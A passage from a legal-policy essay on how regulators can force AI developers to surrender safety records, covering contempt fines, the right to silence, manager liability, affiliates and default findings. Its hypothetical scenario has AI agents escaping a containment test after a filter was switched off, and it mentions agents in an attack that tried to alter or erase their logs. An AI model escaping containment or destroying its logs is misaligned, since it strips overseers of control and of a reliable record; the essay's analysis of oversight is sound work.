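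Oakes put IBM's fine at 5% of its daily earnings, meaning profit. IBM's revenue in 1972 was about $9.5 billion, so the fine was about 0.6% of its daily revenue. The same share of the example developer's revenue would be about $315,000 a day.

For comparison, Pan lists later court fines of $50,000 a day against a state-owned corporation and the three Chinese banks, and $25,000 a day against the tobacco company Philip Morris. Philip Morris had annual profits of $190 million, so its fine was also about 5% of daily profit. Profit would be a poor measure for an AI developer that spends more than it earns, because there would be no profit to take 5% of. A judge could better estimate what the developer could pay from its turnover and available cash.

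IBM had wanted the judge to hold it in contempt because it thought it could then appeal, as government lawyers had repeatedly said. But the appeals court ruled that IBM would have to wait until the competition case ended, though it could then ask for its money back. An AI developer held in contempt for resisting an FTC demand could appeal at once because, as Oakes explained, a contempt order is final when enforcing the demand is the only matter before the court. The developer would still have to persuade a court to suspend the fine during the appeal. Two courts refused to do this for Twitter, so it paid the $350,000 into a court account while it appealed.

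### When a fine requires a jury

Under *Bagwell*, the case about the Virginia coal strike, a judge needs no jury to impose an ordinary daily fine for withholding documents. But a badly designed fine could count as criminal.

A fixed fine of $1 million for each missing log would probably be criminal, because the developer couldn't reduce it by sending the logs later. A daily fine would probably also be criminal if it kept growing after the developer had proved that the logs no longer existed. The scope of the order also matters. In *Bagwell*, the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted the Virginia injunction with the few specific acts that would have let the union avoid the $2.8 million fine in 1947. A fine for disobeying an order to deliver the Harbour logs is therefore less likely to be criminal than a fine for disobeying a general order to cooperate.

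The size of a fine doesn't by itself make it criminal. Oakes compared IBM's fine with jailing a witness who refuses to testify, which is severe but still civil because he can end it by testifying. If a fine is criminal for some other reason, it requires a jury only if it is serious. The Court had no doubt that $52 million was serious, but it did not say how large a fine must be to count as serious.

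### Flat and doubling fines

A flat fine of $50,000 a day would be about 0.09% of the example developer's daily revenue. After a year, the developer would owe about $18 million, or eight hours' revenue. A fine that starts at $50,000 but doubles daily quickly becomes much larger. The table also shows a doubling fine capped at $2.74 million a day, the daily revenue of the product whose safety records the developer is withholding.

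| Days without compliance | Total at a flat $50,000 a day | Total if the fine doubles daily | Total if it doubles up to $2.74 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $150,000 | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| 10 | $500,000 | $51 million | $14 million |
| 20 | $1 million | $52 billion | $42 million |
| 30 | $1.5 million | $54 trillion | $69 million |

The inequality for fines, g > p × (d + f), shows the advantage of the doubling fine. If the developer has plenty of assets in the United States, p is close to one, and there is no separate one-off fine, so f is zero. The developer then compares only its daily gain from secrecy, g, with the daily fine, d. If secrecy is worth $1 million a day, the developer can pay a flat $50,000 a day for as long as it likes. With the doubling fine, it would pay $1.55 million over five days and comply before the sixth day's fine of $1.6 million. Even if secrecy were worth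 $10 million a day, it would hold out for only three more days.

A judge who sets a flat fine has to guess what secrecy is worth to the firm, and if the guess is too low, the firm is better off paying than handing over the information. A fine that keeps doubling until the firm complies removes the need to guess, because it eventually exceeds the value of secrecy.

But a doubling fine punishes honest delay very heavily. If the developer really needed 20 days to extract the logs, it would owe more than two and a half years' turnover by the time it finished. Before starting the fine, a judge should ask how long the work will take, as the judge in Twitter's case did. The lawyers should also be able to get a quick ruling if a technical problem comes up.

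A doubling fine also needs a limit. Twitter pointed out on appeal that its fine would have exceeded the world's economic output after about a month. Pan agreed that doubling would generally be improper without a limit on the daily fine. She upheld this one because Twitter had not objected to the formula when it had the chance, and $350,000 was reasonable for a company that had sold for more than $40 billion. Another firm would probably object immediately, so a judge imposing a doubling fine should set a limit at the start.

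An earlier doubling fine, against Yonkers, a city just north of New York, did get a limit. A court had found that the city had deliberately segregated its public housing. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Spallone v. United States* (1990), Yonkers agreed to pass a housing law and then refused. In August 1988 a judge fined it $100 for the first day and doubled the fine daily. The fines would have used up the city's $337 million operating budget after 22 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals Court Delays Fines, Jail Terms in Bitter Yonkers Housing Bias Conflict*. By the 28th day, they would have totaled $26 billion, according to a U.S. Supreme Court opinion.

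An appeals court suspended the fine after about a week, then allowed it to resume, capped at $1 million a day. The city council passed the law on 9 September, when the daily fine was close to that cap. The city and four councillors later asked for the return of the $833,200 they had paid in fines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yonkers Asks High Court to Void Contempt Fines*.

The Yonkers case is better evidence than the Twitter case that doubling a fine works. Twitter had told the judge it could comply before the judge adopted the doubling formula, and it might have complied just as quickly under a flat fine. Yonkers tolerated the small early fines and gave in only when they became large. But state officials were also pressuring the city, and the Supreme Court had just refused to suspend the fine, so the doubling may not be the only reason Yonkers gave in.

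In *Spallone*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an old rule that judges must use "the least possible power adequate to the end proposed". For the example developer, this suggests limiting the daily fine to slightly more than the most the company could gain from a day of secrecy. The product's revenue of $2.74 million a day is a reasonable estimate of that gain, and the doubling fine would reach that amount on the seventh day. The judge would need a higher limit if the records threatened the whole company. Once the fine is clearly larger than any possible gain, raising it further adds little pressure and starts to look like punishment.

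The constitutional ban on excessive fines probably wouldn't set a lower cap. The Second Circuit (1993) rejected this objection from people whom a judge had fined for refusing to testify before a grand jury, reasoning that they could avoid paying by testifying. It treated fines against a city as a different matter. A developer that was still searching for the logs would have a stronger case than someone who refused to testify.

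### When the firm still refuses

Even a very heavy fine can fail to force compliance. In 1985 a grand jury investigating credit card fraud subpoenaed the fundraising records of the National Democratic Policy Committee, which raised money for the politician Lyndon LaRouche. The committee didn't appear, so a judge fined it $10,000 a day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1989) says the committee itself reported raising at least $400,000 a year. If it raised little more than that, a year of fines would have cost about nine times its annual income.

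The committee produced some documents, but refused a court order to send an official who could testify that they were complete. In October 1986, a year and a half after the fine began, federal agents searched two offices and found thousands of index cards about donors that the committee had never handed over. The judge noted that someone had burned many of the cards.

The judge set the committee's debt at $5.11 million. An appeals court ruled that the fine could grow only until the grand jury expired in January 1986, and the government then asked for $2.77 million. The committee still owed the fine for the days when it could have complied. Complying, or losing the chance to comply, stops a daily fine from growing but doesn't cancel the debt. Otherwise, the appeals court said, the law would "only encourage stonewalling".

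The committee had a strong reason to keep withholding its records, since they might be evidence of serious crimes. A court later sentenced LaRouche and six others to prison for crimes connected with fundraising. An AI developer could have a similar reason to refuse if its logs might be evidence that executives had covered up an attack. The FTC can't search the developer's offices itself, but it could refer the case to the Department of Justice, which could ask a judge for a search warrant. The FTC should also avoid closing its investigation too early, because a court might decide that the daily fine ended when the investigation did.

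If a fine fails, a judge can jail the people responsible for the refusal or, in a lawsuit, strike out the firm's defence. In the tax case against commodities trader Marc Rich's company, the government also froze the company's assets.

### The English shortcut

English law allows some regulators to skip the first court order. Under section 177 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, if a firm ignores an official's demand, the official can certify this in writing to the High Court. If the court finds that the firm had no reasonable excuse, it can treat the firm and its directors as if they were in contempt.

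This could save months, but the court still has to consider the firm's objections, which the firm will raise as its excuse at the contempt hearing. English judges also require proof of contempt beyond reasonable doubt, so the regulator's demand needs to be very precise. The firm may fairly complain that no judge told it to comply before the regulator accused it of contempt. A court might therefore give it one last deadline, which would make the procedure more like the American one.

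English courts also usually punish contempt with a fixed fine, which puts no further pressure on someone who has paid it. In the 1980s, government inspectors investigating insider dealing used an earlier version of the certification power against Jeremy Warner, a journalist who refused to name his sources. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled he had no reasonable excuse for refusing, and in 1988 the High Court fined him £20,000.

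Certification would rarely help against an AI developer at present. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, could use it if it were investigating trades made by a developer's agents. Ofcom and the competition authority mostly rely on their own fines. The data protection regulator can also fine a firm, or ask a court to order it to answer. A firm that disobeyed the order would be in contempt, much as it would be in the United States.

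## How companies differ from individuals

A judge can jail a person for contempt, but not a company. However, people often have a right to silence that companies lack. Companies can act only through people, so a regulator that wants a company's records usually has to deal with both sets of rules.

### The right to silence in the United States

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people, but not companies, from having to give evidence against themselves. The US Supreme Court's *Braswell v. United States* (1988) traces this rule to *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), in which an officer refused to hand over records on his company's behalf. The Court reasoned that the state creates corporations and may therefore inspect their books.

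That reasoning didn't apply to labour unions, which don't owe their existence to the state. When the Court extended the rule to them in 1944, it argued instead that people who keep an organisation's records hold them for the organisation, so the records aren't their private papers. In 1974 the Court applied the rule even to a law firm that had only three members and had already dissolved. The US Department of Justice (2019) describes a more recent case in which a judge applied it to limited liability companies.

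Randy Braswell tried to get around the rule. He traded in equipment, land, timber, and oil and gas interests through two companies that he alone ran, although his wife and mother were also directors. When a grand jury demanded the companies' records from him in 1986, he accepted that their contents were not protected. He objected to the act of handing them over, because it would show the government that the records existed, that he had them, and that they were the ones it had asked for.

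The Court had accepted this argument four years earlier from a man who ran his business in his own name. Braswell had also run his business that way until 1980, when he set up the first of his companies. Because the records now belonged to the companies, the Court rejected his argument by five votes to four, holding that he would be handing them over as the companies' agent. Prosecutors could not tell a jury that he had personally delivered the records, but they could say that the companies had, and the jury could infer from his position that he knew what was in them.

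Justice Kennedy, writing for the four dissenters, objected that Braswell was losing his own right because the companies that employed him had none. He thought that by limiting what prosecutors could tell the jury, the majority had conceded that handing over the records would incriminate Braswell, since he would not otherwise need that protection. He has a point, but the majority's practical worry was also serious. Most of the evidence against a company is in its own files, so if employees could refuse to produce them, the company would in effect have a right to silence.

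Employees can still refuse to give testimony that would incriminate them. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), a union official told a grand jury that he didn't have the union's books and refused to say where they were. The Court overturned his punishment for contempt. Someone who keeps an organisation's records must produce them, but the government can't make him "condemn himself by his own oral testimony" unless it first gives him immunity from prosecution.

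Immunity is an option for a regulator that cares more about the facts than about convicting the witness. The government can use the witness's testimony freely against the company, but it can't use the testimony, or anything it learns from it, against the witness. If it prosecutes him later, it has to prove that all its evidence came from somewhere else, which can be difficult even when it's true.

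### The right to silence in Europe

EU law gives companies a little more protection than American law does. The leading case is *Orkem* (1989), about a European Commission competition investigation. The Commission can make a company supply facts and documents, even if they prove that the company broke the law, but it can't demand answers that might amount to admitting the infringement, because proving that is the Commission's job. The Court of Justice (1989) gave the same reasons the same day in a case brought by the chemical company Solvay, where it cancelled three of the Commission's questions and left the rest in force.

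A later case about steel tubes shows more clearly where the line falls. The Commission suspected that European and Japanese producers were meeting to fix prices. It asked the German producer Mannesmann for the dates and places of the meetings, the attendees' names and travel records, and any invitations or minutes. If Mannesmann couldn't find documents about a meeting, the Commission asked it to describe the meeting's purpose and what the participants had decided. Mannesmann refused to answer any of these questions.

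In *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), the Court of First Instance rejected an absolute right to silence because it would have hindered the Commission too much. But it held that the Commission's questions about purpose and decisions went too far, since an honest answer might have been a confession. A company that hands over facts can still defend itself by arguing later that they mean something other than what the Commission thinks.

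If courts applied these cases to the AI Act, the Commission could ask the example developer to say who received an alert during the Harbour test, when, and what they did next. It would have a weaker legal basis for asking why the developer had failed to assess the risk properly. But it could get much of that information by demanding the drafts of the risk assessment and the comments on them.

Individuals have a fuller right to silence than companies. Italy's financial regulator, Consob, fined a man known as DB €300,000 for insider dealing and passing on inside information. It fined him another €50,000 for repeatedly postponing his hearing and then refusing to answer questions. In *Consob* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that regulators can't punish a person for refusing to give answers that might establish that he committed a crime. The same applies to a regulatory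 offence if the penalty is criminal in nature, which depends partly on how severe it is. The right covers questions of fact as well as confessions, and the Court refused to apply the *Orkem* rule to individuals.

DB's right to silence did not cover everything he had done, though. The Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-481/19* (2021), states that people can't use the right to skip or delay a hearing. An engineer afraid of self-incrimination would therefore have to attend and decline to answer there.

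The usual justification for treating individuals differently from companies is human dignity. Clyde & Co's *You have the right to remain silent* (2026) describes a German ruling that a company can't refuse to disclose information by claiming a right against self-incrimination, because dignity belongs to natural persons. The court also noted that the claimant faced no risk of prosecution. Most AI developers would find it hard to escape the dignity reasoning because they are companies, even if they argued that they did face prosecution.

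### How long a judge can keep someone in jail

In American federal courts, 28 U.S.C. 1826 lets a judge confine a witness who refuses without just cause to testify or produce records. The confinement lasts until the witness is willing to comply, but no longer than the court proceeding or the grand jury's term, and never more than eighteen months.

This limit doesn't cover every kind of refusal. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *United States v. Thomas Thompson* summarises the case of a man who twice refused to testify about his finances. A judge jailed him indefinitely for civil contempt and fined him $1,000 a day. After more than eighteen months in jail, he asked an appeals court to release him. The court said the limit would have applied if he had done nothing worse than refuse to testify.

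Martin Armstrong, a financial adviser, spent about seven years in jail for civil contempt. According to the US Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, he was jailed for refusing, as a corporate custodian, to surrender company property. He too argued that the statute entitled him to release, but he lost in the appeals court. A company officer who withholds assets may therefore face much longer confinement than a witness who refuses to testify.

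State courts have their own rules. In 1995 a Pennsylvania judge jailed H. Beatty Chadwick, a lawyer, for failing to produce about $2.5 million during his divorce. Chadwick said he no longer had the money. In 2002 a federal appeals court refused to free him, holding that the Constitution sets no fixed limit on how long a person can be jailed for refusing to comply, as long as he is still able to. Chadwick had still not produced the money in 2009, when a judge released him after fourteen years, having decided that keeping him in jail would no longer make him pay.

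Fines are also a heavier burden on individuals than on companies. In its brief about the LaRouche fundraising committee, the U.S. Department of Justice lists a fine of $5,000 a day on an individual witness alongside IBM's $150,000 a day. For a hypothetical engineer earning $500,000 a year, $5,000 a day is more than three and a half times her daily pay. The same multiple of the example developer's daily revenue would be $200 million a day, and no court fine described so far comes near that, apart from the doubling fines that judges never let run. Revenue isn't equivalent to pay, because a company has to cover its costs from it, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

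A judge can pressure a company only through its money, property, permission to trade, or people.

### Who has to carry out the order

An order to a company also binds the people who run it. The leading case is *Wilson v. United States*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1911. A grand jury ordered the United Wireless Telegraph Company to produce books containing copies of its president's letters and telegrams. The president, C. C. Wilson, had the books and refused to hand them over. He said that they held some of his personal letters, that he needed them for his defence against other charges, and that they might incriminate him. A judge jailed him until he stopped obstructing the company.

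The grand jury then served a second demand on the company's secretary, five directors and Wilson, its president. The five directors, a majority of the board, passed a resolution demanding the books from Wilson and showed it to the court. He still refused, and the judge ordered him back to jail.

The Supreme Court upheld both orders. It held that a command to a company is in effect a command to those responsible for running it. If they know about the order and block it, or don't do what they can to carry it out, a judge can punish them for contempt. The trial court had offered to remove Wilson's personal letters from the books, so he could not use the personal letters as a reason to withhold the business ones. A manager at an AI developer who mixed private and work messages on a company account probably could not use the private messages to withhold the work messages either.

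Two other businessmen, Wheeler and Shaw, challenged the rule the next year. According to the US Supreme Court, a judge followed *Wilson* and ordered them held in custody until they let their company, Wheeler & Shaw, hand over its books.

The rule applies only to an officer who knows about the order and has some power to carry it out, so it doesn't cover a junior employee who can't open the archive. A regulator should therefore ask the judge to name the responsible officers in the order, and then deliver a copy to each of them.

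The AI Act requires much less of individuals. In the European Commission's text, Article 91(5) requires the people authorised to represent a company, by law or by its statutes, to supply the information on the provider's behalf. EU competition law had nearly the same wording in 1962. Because the answer has to come from somebody who can speak for the company, it is harder for the company to disown later. But the fines in Article 101 are for providers, so a director who signs a misleading reply for a corporate provider exposes the company to a fine but is not personally fined under the AI Act.

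British law goes further for online services. When Ofcom demands information from a company under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can also require the company to name a senior manager who could reasonably be expected to ensure that it complies. If the company commits the offence of not complying, the manager also commits an offence, unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who didn't know that the company had named them has a defence. Giving false information and destroying information are related offences. The most serious offences carry up to two years in prison.

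Wilson was confined to force compliance, whereas the penalty threatened here is a punishment. A manager who has committed the offence can still face prosecution after the company complies, so the threat is strongest before the deadline. Prosecutors also need to get the manager into a British court, which would be hard if he lived in California. The Act covers online services such as social networks and search engines, so it would apply to some chatbots but not to the internal testing of a model.

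### For and against making managers liable

A company that withholds records and pays a fine is spending its shareholders' money. The managers who decided to withhold the records may still gain, for example if their shares rise because the company can release its product on time. Personal liability gives those managers a reason to comply. The company as a whole may gain a lot from secrecy, but the decision is often up to a few people whose own gains are far smaller and may not be worth the risk of prison.

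Liability can also help an honest manager inside a company. A head of safety whom the company has named to the regulator can tell colleagues that she needs the logs by Friday because she will answer for them personally. The directors of United Wireless behaved similarly after the grand jury served them with its demand. They may have wanted to comply anyway, so one case from 1910 can't settle whether liability has this effect, but their split with Wilson helped the prosecutors.

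Some evidence comes from banking. Since 2016, senior British bankers have had to accept responsibility in writing for particular parts of their bank's business, and regulators can fine them if they don't take reasonable steps to prevent breaches there. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the banks, reviewed the system in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the system had improved individual behaviour. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the survey was not specifically about information demands.

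Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in 2016, when hackers stole data on about 57 million users and drivers. The FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, but Uber didn't tell it about the new one. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a crime, and a judge later sentenced him to three years' probation. The case was widely known among security chiefs and probably made some of them more careful about what they told regulators.

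Critics of personal liability also often cite Sullivan's case. At the sentencing, the judge wondered why prosecutors had not charged Uber's former chief executive as well. A company that has to name a responsible manager has a strong incentive to choose someone expendable, with an impressive title and little control over the records. The British requirement that the manager be able to get the demand answered is meant to prevent this, but Ofcom knows much less about the company's chain of command than the company does.

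Defensive behaviour may be the more serious problem for a regulator that wants information. Managers who fear prosecution tend to write less down and send more of what they do write through lawyers, where it may become privileged. They may also stop talking. The mine safety directors who took Ayres and Braithwaite's inspectors aside would have been less forthcoming if the conversation could have sent them to prison. Personal liability can make a manager a suspect, with a right to silence that the company lacks.

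Few people know how to secure the most advanced models, and some of them may turn down a job that carries a risk of prosecution. This worry is plausible but hard to check, because most of the evidence is what security executives say, and they have a personal stake in the question.

These objections are much stronger against holding managers liable for the AI incident itself than for leaving a demand unanswered. Nobody can guarantee that a model will never escape from a test, but a manager can make sure that somebody looks for the logs, sends what they find and doesn't lie about the rest. This narrow duty requires only what an honest manager would do anyway, and it gives her less reason to fear talking about what went wrong than liability for the incident would.

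### Affiliates, successors and insolvent companies

Unlike a person, a company can avoid a question by splitting its work and records among affiliates. One affiliate may train a model, another may store the logs and a third may sell the product. Each could truthfully tell a regulator that it doesn't have everything the regulator wants.

American courts require a company that receives a subpoena to produce the documents it controls, wherever they are. In the tax case against Marc Rich's company, an appeals court ruled in 1983 that the Swiss parent had to produce records it kept in Switzerland. A parent nearly always controls the files of a subsidiary it fully owns, because it can order the subsidiary to send them.

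Compelling information is harder when the regulator can reach only a subsidiary, which usually can't give orders to its parent or to a sister company. Some American courts require the subsidiary to produce documents only if it has a legal right to them. Others require it to produce any it can get in practice, for instance because its staff use them in their everyday work. Under this second test, a sales affiliate whose engineers open a parent or sister company's logs every week would have trouble refusing to produce them on the grounds that they belong to another company.

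EU competition law treats companies under common control as a single "undertaking". If a parent owns all of a subsidiary, the Court of Justice presumes that the parent decides how the subsidiary behaves, and the Commission can fine the parent for the subsidiary's violations. The parent can try to rebut this presumption but rarely succeeds.

It is less clear that this applies to model providers under the AI Act. Articles 91 and 101 refer to the "provider", and Article 101 bases the maximum fine on "their" turnover. If the example developer put its model in a subsidiary with a turnover of only €100 million, the subsidiary could argue that its maximum fine was €15 million, not the €600 million the whole group would face. The Commission would surely reply that a group can't cut its maximum fine by 97.5% by moving its model to a subsidiary, and a court might well agree, but the subsidiary's argument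 would be weaker if the Act mentioned the group's turnover.

Companies can also change identity during an investigation. When two companies merge, the surviving company normally takes over the duties of the one that disappears. X Corp argued in Australia that a demand sent to Twitter lapsed when Twitter ceased to exist, and lost. By contrast, in most American states a company that buys another's assets doesn't take on the seller's liabilities unless it agreed to, the deal was really a merger, the buyer is just the old company under a new name, or the purpose was to cheat creditors.

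An asset sale can also make information demands harder to answer, because the buyer may get the servers while the people who understand them stay with the seller or leave altogether. A regulator that hears about a planned sale should send its demand to both companies before the deal closes and ask the seller to keep a full copy of the records.

Insolvency weakens fines far more than it weakens a regulator's demand for information. An American bankruptcy stops most creditors from pursuing the company, but a regulator can still enforce the law against it. The regulator can't, however, collect fines ahead of other creditors. A daily fine then does little to make the company comply, since the money mostly comes out of what other creditors would have received.

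Bankruptcy can even help a regulator get information. In *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985), the American regulator of commodity trading was investigating a bankrupt broker, and the broker's former lawyer refused to answer questions, citing legal privilege. The trustee who had taken over the company waived the privilege, and the Supreme Court held that this decision was his to make and no longer belonged to the old managers.

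### When an affiliate holds the logs

Suppose the example developer is an American company whose wholly owned research subsidiary in another country ran the Harbour test. The subsidiary keeps the logs in a format its engineers invented, which only four of them can read reliably. One of the four switched off a network filter shortly before the agents escaped, and she is afraid of prosecution.

If the FTC wanted the logs, it should send its demand to the parent, which controls them because it owns all of the subsidiary and can tell it what to do. Neither company has a Fifth Amendment right to silence. The engineer would also have to hand over any company records she held, including the command that switched off the filter, because under *Braswell* she can't refuse on the ground that they might incriminate her.

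But she wouldn't have to explain them to American investigators if her answers might incriminate her. The company would still have to find somebody else who can answer for it. In *Braswell*, the Supreme Court recognized that this is harder when only one person knows about the documents, because a substitute has to search without a guide. Here, any of three other engineers could be the substitute. If she were the only one who knew why the filter was off, the FTC would have to decide whether to offer her immunity in exchange for her account, which would require the Attorney General's approval.

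To depend less on the four engineers, the FTC should demand the software that reads the logs, the documentation of their format, and a worked example in which an engineer with nothing to fear translates one hour of logs into plain English. It should ask for these before the logs themselves, because the logs would be of little use to anyone if the engineers resigned, which they could do at any time.

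If the parent company ignored a court order, the judge could also hold its chief executive in contempt, provided she knew about the order and could have had it carried out. Jailing an engineer would make sense only if he was personally blocking access. An engineer who finds the work slow is not disobeying the order, and jailing him would remove one of the few people able to do the work.

The European Commission would have a harder time getting the logs. It could demand them from whichever company is the provider, and Article 91(5) would require someone with authority at that company to send them. If the parent is the provider, the Commission could reasonably expect it to get the logs from its subsidiary. If the group had made a small sales company in Dublin the provider, that company might say that it had asked the research subsidiary for the logs and the subsidiary had refused. The Commission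 could still fine the sales company, but perhaps no more than €15 million.

The engineers themselves are also harder for the Commission to question. Article 91 allows it to question the provider but doesn't mention the provider's staff. If all four engineers left the company, an American court could still order those within its jurisdiction to testify, and jail them for up to eighteen months if they refused. The Commission would have to rely on whatever the provider could still explain.

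## Deciding without the missing information

A firm that can afford its fines can go on withholding its records, and even holding it in contempt sometimes fails to get them released, as happened with the LaRouche fundraising committee. A default finding settles the disputed point against the firm without waiting for the records.

A default finding reduces what a firm gains from secrecy, whereas fines and contempt penalize it. In the inequality for fines, g > p × (d + f), the example developer gained €1 million a day because the regulator couldn't show that its product was unsafe. If the regulator may treat the product as unsafe until it sees the records, most of that gain disappears. Because the regulator doesn't have to collect any money, a default finding can work against a firm with no local assets, as long as the firm wants something that the regulator can refuse. Some of the gain may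 remain if the firm is also hiding trade secrets or evidence of a crime.

### From one fact to the whole case

Suppose the FTC has sued the example developer for misleading customers about how well it contains its agents, and the developer withholds the alert records from the night of the Harbour escape. The mildest default finding is an adverse inference, which allows the judge or jury to conclude that the records would have hurt the developer's case, for instance by showing that staff saw and ignored a warning. They don't have to conclude this, and the developer can still call a witness to testify that nobody saw a warning.

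A judge can go further and treat it as established that the developer's staff ignored a warning. The developer can't then dispute that fact in the case, but the FTC still has to prove everything else, such as that the developer's statements misled customers.

In the most extreme cases, the judge strikes out the developer's defence and enters a default judgment, so the FTC wins the whole case without a trial.

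In American federal courts, these powers come mainly from Rule 37(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which applies once a party has disobeyed a court order to provide evidence. The FTC would have to ask the developer for the records, get a court order when the developer refused, and then show that the developer had disobeyed it. The judge could then take facts as established, forbid the developer to dispute a point or offer evidence on it, strike out all or part of its defence, or enter a default judgment. As Josephs notes in the University of Chicago Law Review, the rule also allows "further just orders", which could include an adverse inference.

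All this requires a lawsuit. While the FTC is still investigating, there is no claim for a judge to decide against the developer, so the FTC would have to rely on contempt.

Rule 37(e) sets a stricter test for presuming the worst about electronic records that no longer exist. If a firm should have preserved them but failed to take reasonable steps, a judge may order measures to repair the harm to the other side. But the judge may presume that the records were unfavourable only if the firm meant to deprive the other side of them. This could matter in AI cases, because many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to alter or erase their logs. If an agent succeeded without any person's involvement, the FTC would struggle to show that the developer had meant to destroy evidence.

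### Withheld money and withheld evidence

The US Constitution forbids courts from taking property without due process of law, which normally includes a hearing. A default judgment takes property from a party whose defence the court has refused to hear, so the Supreme Court has had to decide when courts may do this.

In the 1870s, A. R. McDonald won compensation from an international commission. Two men named Hovey and Dole sued him in Washington, saying he had promised them a quarter of it for professional services. McDonald replied that they had acted wrongly. During the case, the court ordered McDonald and a co-defendant to deposit $49,297.50 with it. When they didn't pay, the court struck out their defence and ruled for Hovey and Dole as if the claim were undisputed.

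In *Hovey v. Elliott* (1897), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a court can't refuse to hear a defendant merely to punish him for contempt. The Court reasoned that if it could, then when an accused criminal disobeyed an order, a judge could also sentence him without a trial. The failure of McDonald, a defendant in the case, to pay money as ordered was also no evidence about whether he had promised anyone a quarter of his money.

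Twelve years later, the Court allowed a judge to strike out a defence because the defendant had withheld evidence. Arkansas was suing the Hammond Packing Company, an Illinois meat business, for fixing prices. The suit was one of several against the so-called "Beef Trust", according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Hammond Packing Company v. Arkansas*. The state wanted sixteen of the company's people in the Chicago area to testify and bring its books. Hammond refused outright, claiming that the order to produce them violated its constitutional rights. Under a 1905 state law, the Arkansas court struck out Hammond's defence and ordered it to pay $10,000.

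In *Hammond Packing v. Arkansas* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a judgment against the company, with two justices dissenting. It held that the law could treat Hammond's refusal to produce important evidence as "but an admission of the want of merit in the asserted defense". The Court compared this with the old rule that a defendant who never answers a complaint admits the facts in it.

Hammond had also complained that it could not force unwilling witnesses to testify. But the Arkansas courts had read the law as requiring only an honest effort, so a company that tried and failed would have kept its defence. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers*, the Supreme Court later protected the Swiss company for a similar reason, since a firm's inability to produce records doesn't suggest that it is hiding anything.

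Under these cases, a judge could find that the example developer's model was dangerous if the developer had withheld the model's safety tests, but not if it had only failed to pay a fine. The finding might still be wrong, because a developer may be protecting a trade secret, just as Hammond may have been defending a principle. But the firm could have prevented the mistake by producing the evidence, so it is fairer for the firm, rather than the other side, to bear that risk.

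### How much warning a firm should get

The third case is an example of a careful default finding. A company that mined bauxite in Guinea had bought $20 million of business interruption insurance, half of it from 21 foreign insurers. When the mine had mechanical problems and the insurers refused to pay, the company sued them in Pennsylvania. Most of the foreign insurers argued that the court had no power over them because they did too little business there.

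The mining company asked for copies of the insurers' policies to prove that the court had jurisdiction. The insurers objected to the burden. After the judge overruled them and the mining company narrowed its request, they said their brokers in London had the documents. The judge gave them 90 days to get the documents from the brokers, then another 30. The insurers offered to let the mining company look through about four million files in London. In December 1978 the judge gave them a final 60 days and warned that if they sent nothing, he would assume he had jurisdiction. In April 1979, more than three years after the lawsuit began, he did.

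In *Insurance Corporation of Ireland, Ltd. v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinee* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the finding of jurisdiction over the insurers. The insurers had argued that a court can't gain jurisdiction by assuming that it already has it. The Court replied that the limit on jurisdiction protects the defendant, who can waive it by agreement or by failing to object in time, and that withholding evidence about jurisdiction could have the same effect. Justice Powell agreed with the outcome but thought the majority was weakening the requirement of a real connection between the defendant and the state.

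The Court required a sanction under Rule 37(b) to be just and to concern the same claim as the order that the party disobeyed. The judge's finding was just because the insurers had repeatedly agreed to deadlines and missed them, the claim about their Pennsylvania business was serious, and they had ample warning. They could also have avoided the finding without sending every policy, by producing statistics or other information showing how little business they did there.

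Three other insurers complied with the orders, and the appeals court dismissed the claims against them because they had too little connection with Pennsylvania. This made the inference about the insurers still withholding documents more reasonable, since an insurer with a good defence could win by producing the evidence.

### Trade duties without the exporter's records

American trade officials routinely make default findings. In an anti-dumping case, the Department of Commerce investigates whether a foreign producer is selling goods in the United States for less than their fair value, often measured by the price in the producer's own country. It then sets an import duty to cover the difference. Commerce needs the producer's sales and cost records, but it can't subpoena a factory abroad, so it sends a questionnaire.

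The U.S. Code's *Determinations on basis of facts available* requires the Commerce Department to fill any gap in a producer's answers with other available facts, whatever the reason for the gap. The department may choose facts unfavourable to the producer only if it didn't cooperate "to the best of its ability". In *Nippon Steel v. United States* (2003), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases, interpreted this as maximum effort, which means carelessness and poor record-keeping are no excuse. If an AI regulator had a similar rule, a developer couldn't defend itself by saying that its logs were too disorganised to search.

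The adverse facts can come from an earlier review or from the petition in which American competitors asked for the duty. Petitioners have a reason to exaggerate, so Commerce must check this secondary information against independent sources where practicable. It doesn't have to check a rate it has already applied in the same proceeding.

When Gallant Ocean, a Thai shrimp exporter, didn't answer a questionnaire from the US Commerce Department, Commerce raised the company's duty rate from about 6% to 57.64%. The lower rate was for Thai exporters that Commerce hadn't examined individually, and the higher one came from the petition. On $10 million of shrimp, that would raise the duty from about $600,000 to nearly $5.8 million. The exporters that Commerce examined in the same review received rates of roughly 3% to 11%.

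The Federal Circuit rejected Gallant's rate in 2010 because it bore too little relation to the company's real business. In an earlier case about Italian pasta, the same court had said the rate should be a reasonable estimate of the true one, plus an increase to deter other firms from withholding information. Congress weakened this requirement in 2015. Commerce may now choose the highest eligible rate if the circumstances justify it. It no longer has to estimate what the rate would have been if the producer had cooperated, or show that the rate reflects the producer's "commercial reality".

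A rule requiring an accurate estimate would often be impossible to follow. According to an official explanation of the rule in a document from the U.S. Court of International Trade, nobody can prove that the substitute facts are the best ones without comparing them to the missing information. But the 2015 change makes it easier to set a rate that is mostly a punishment. A producer can at least ask for a new review the following year and get a lower rate by answering, which makes the duty more like a coercive sanction.

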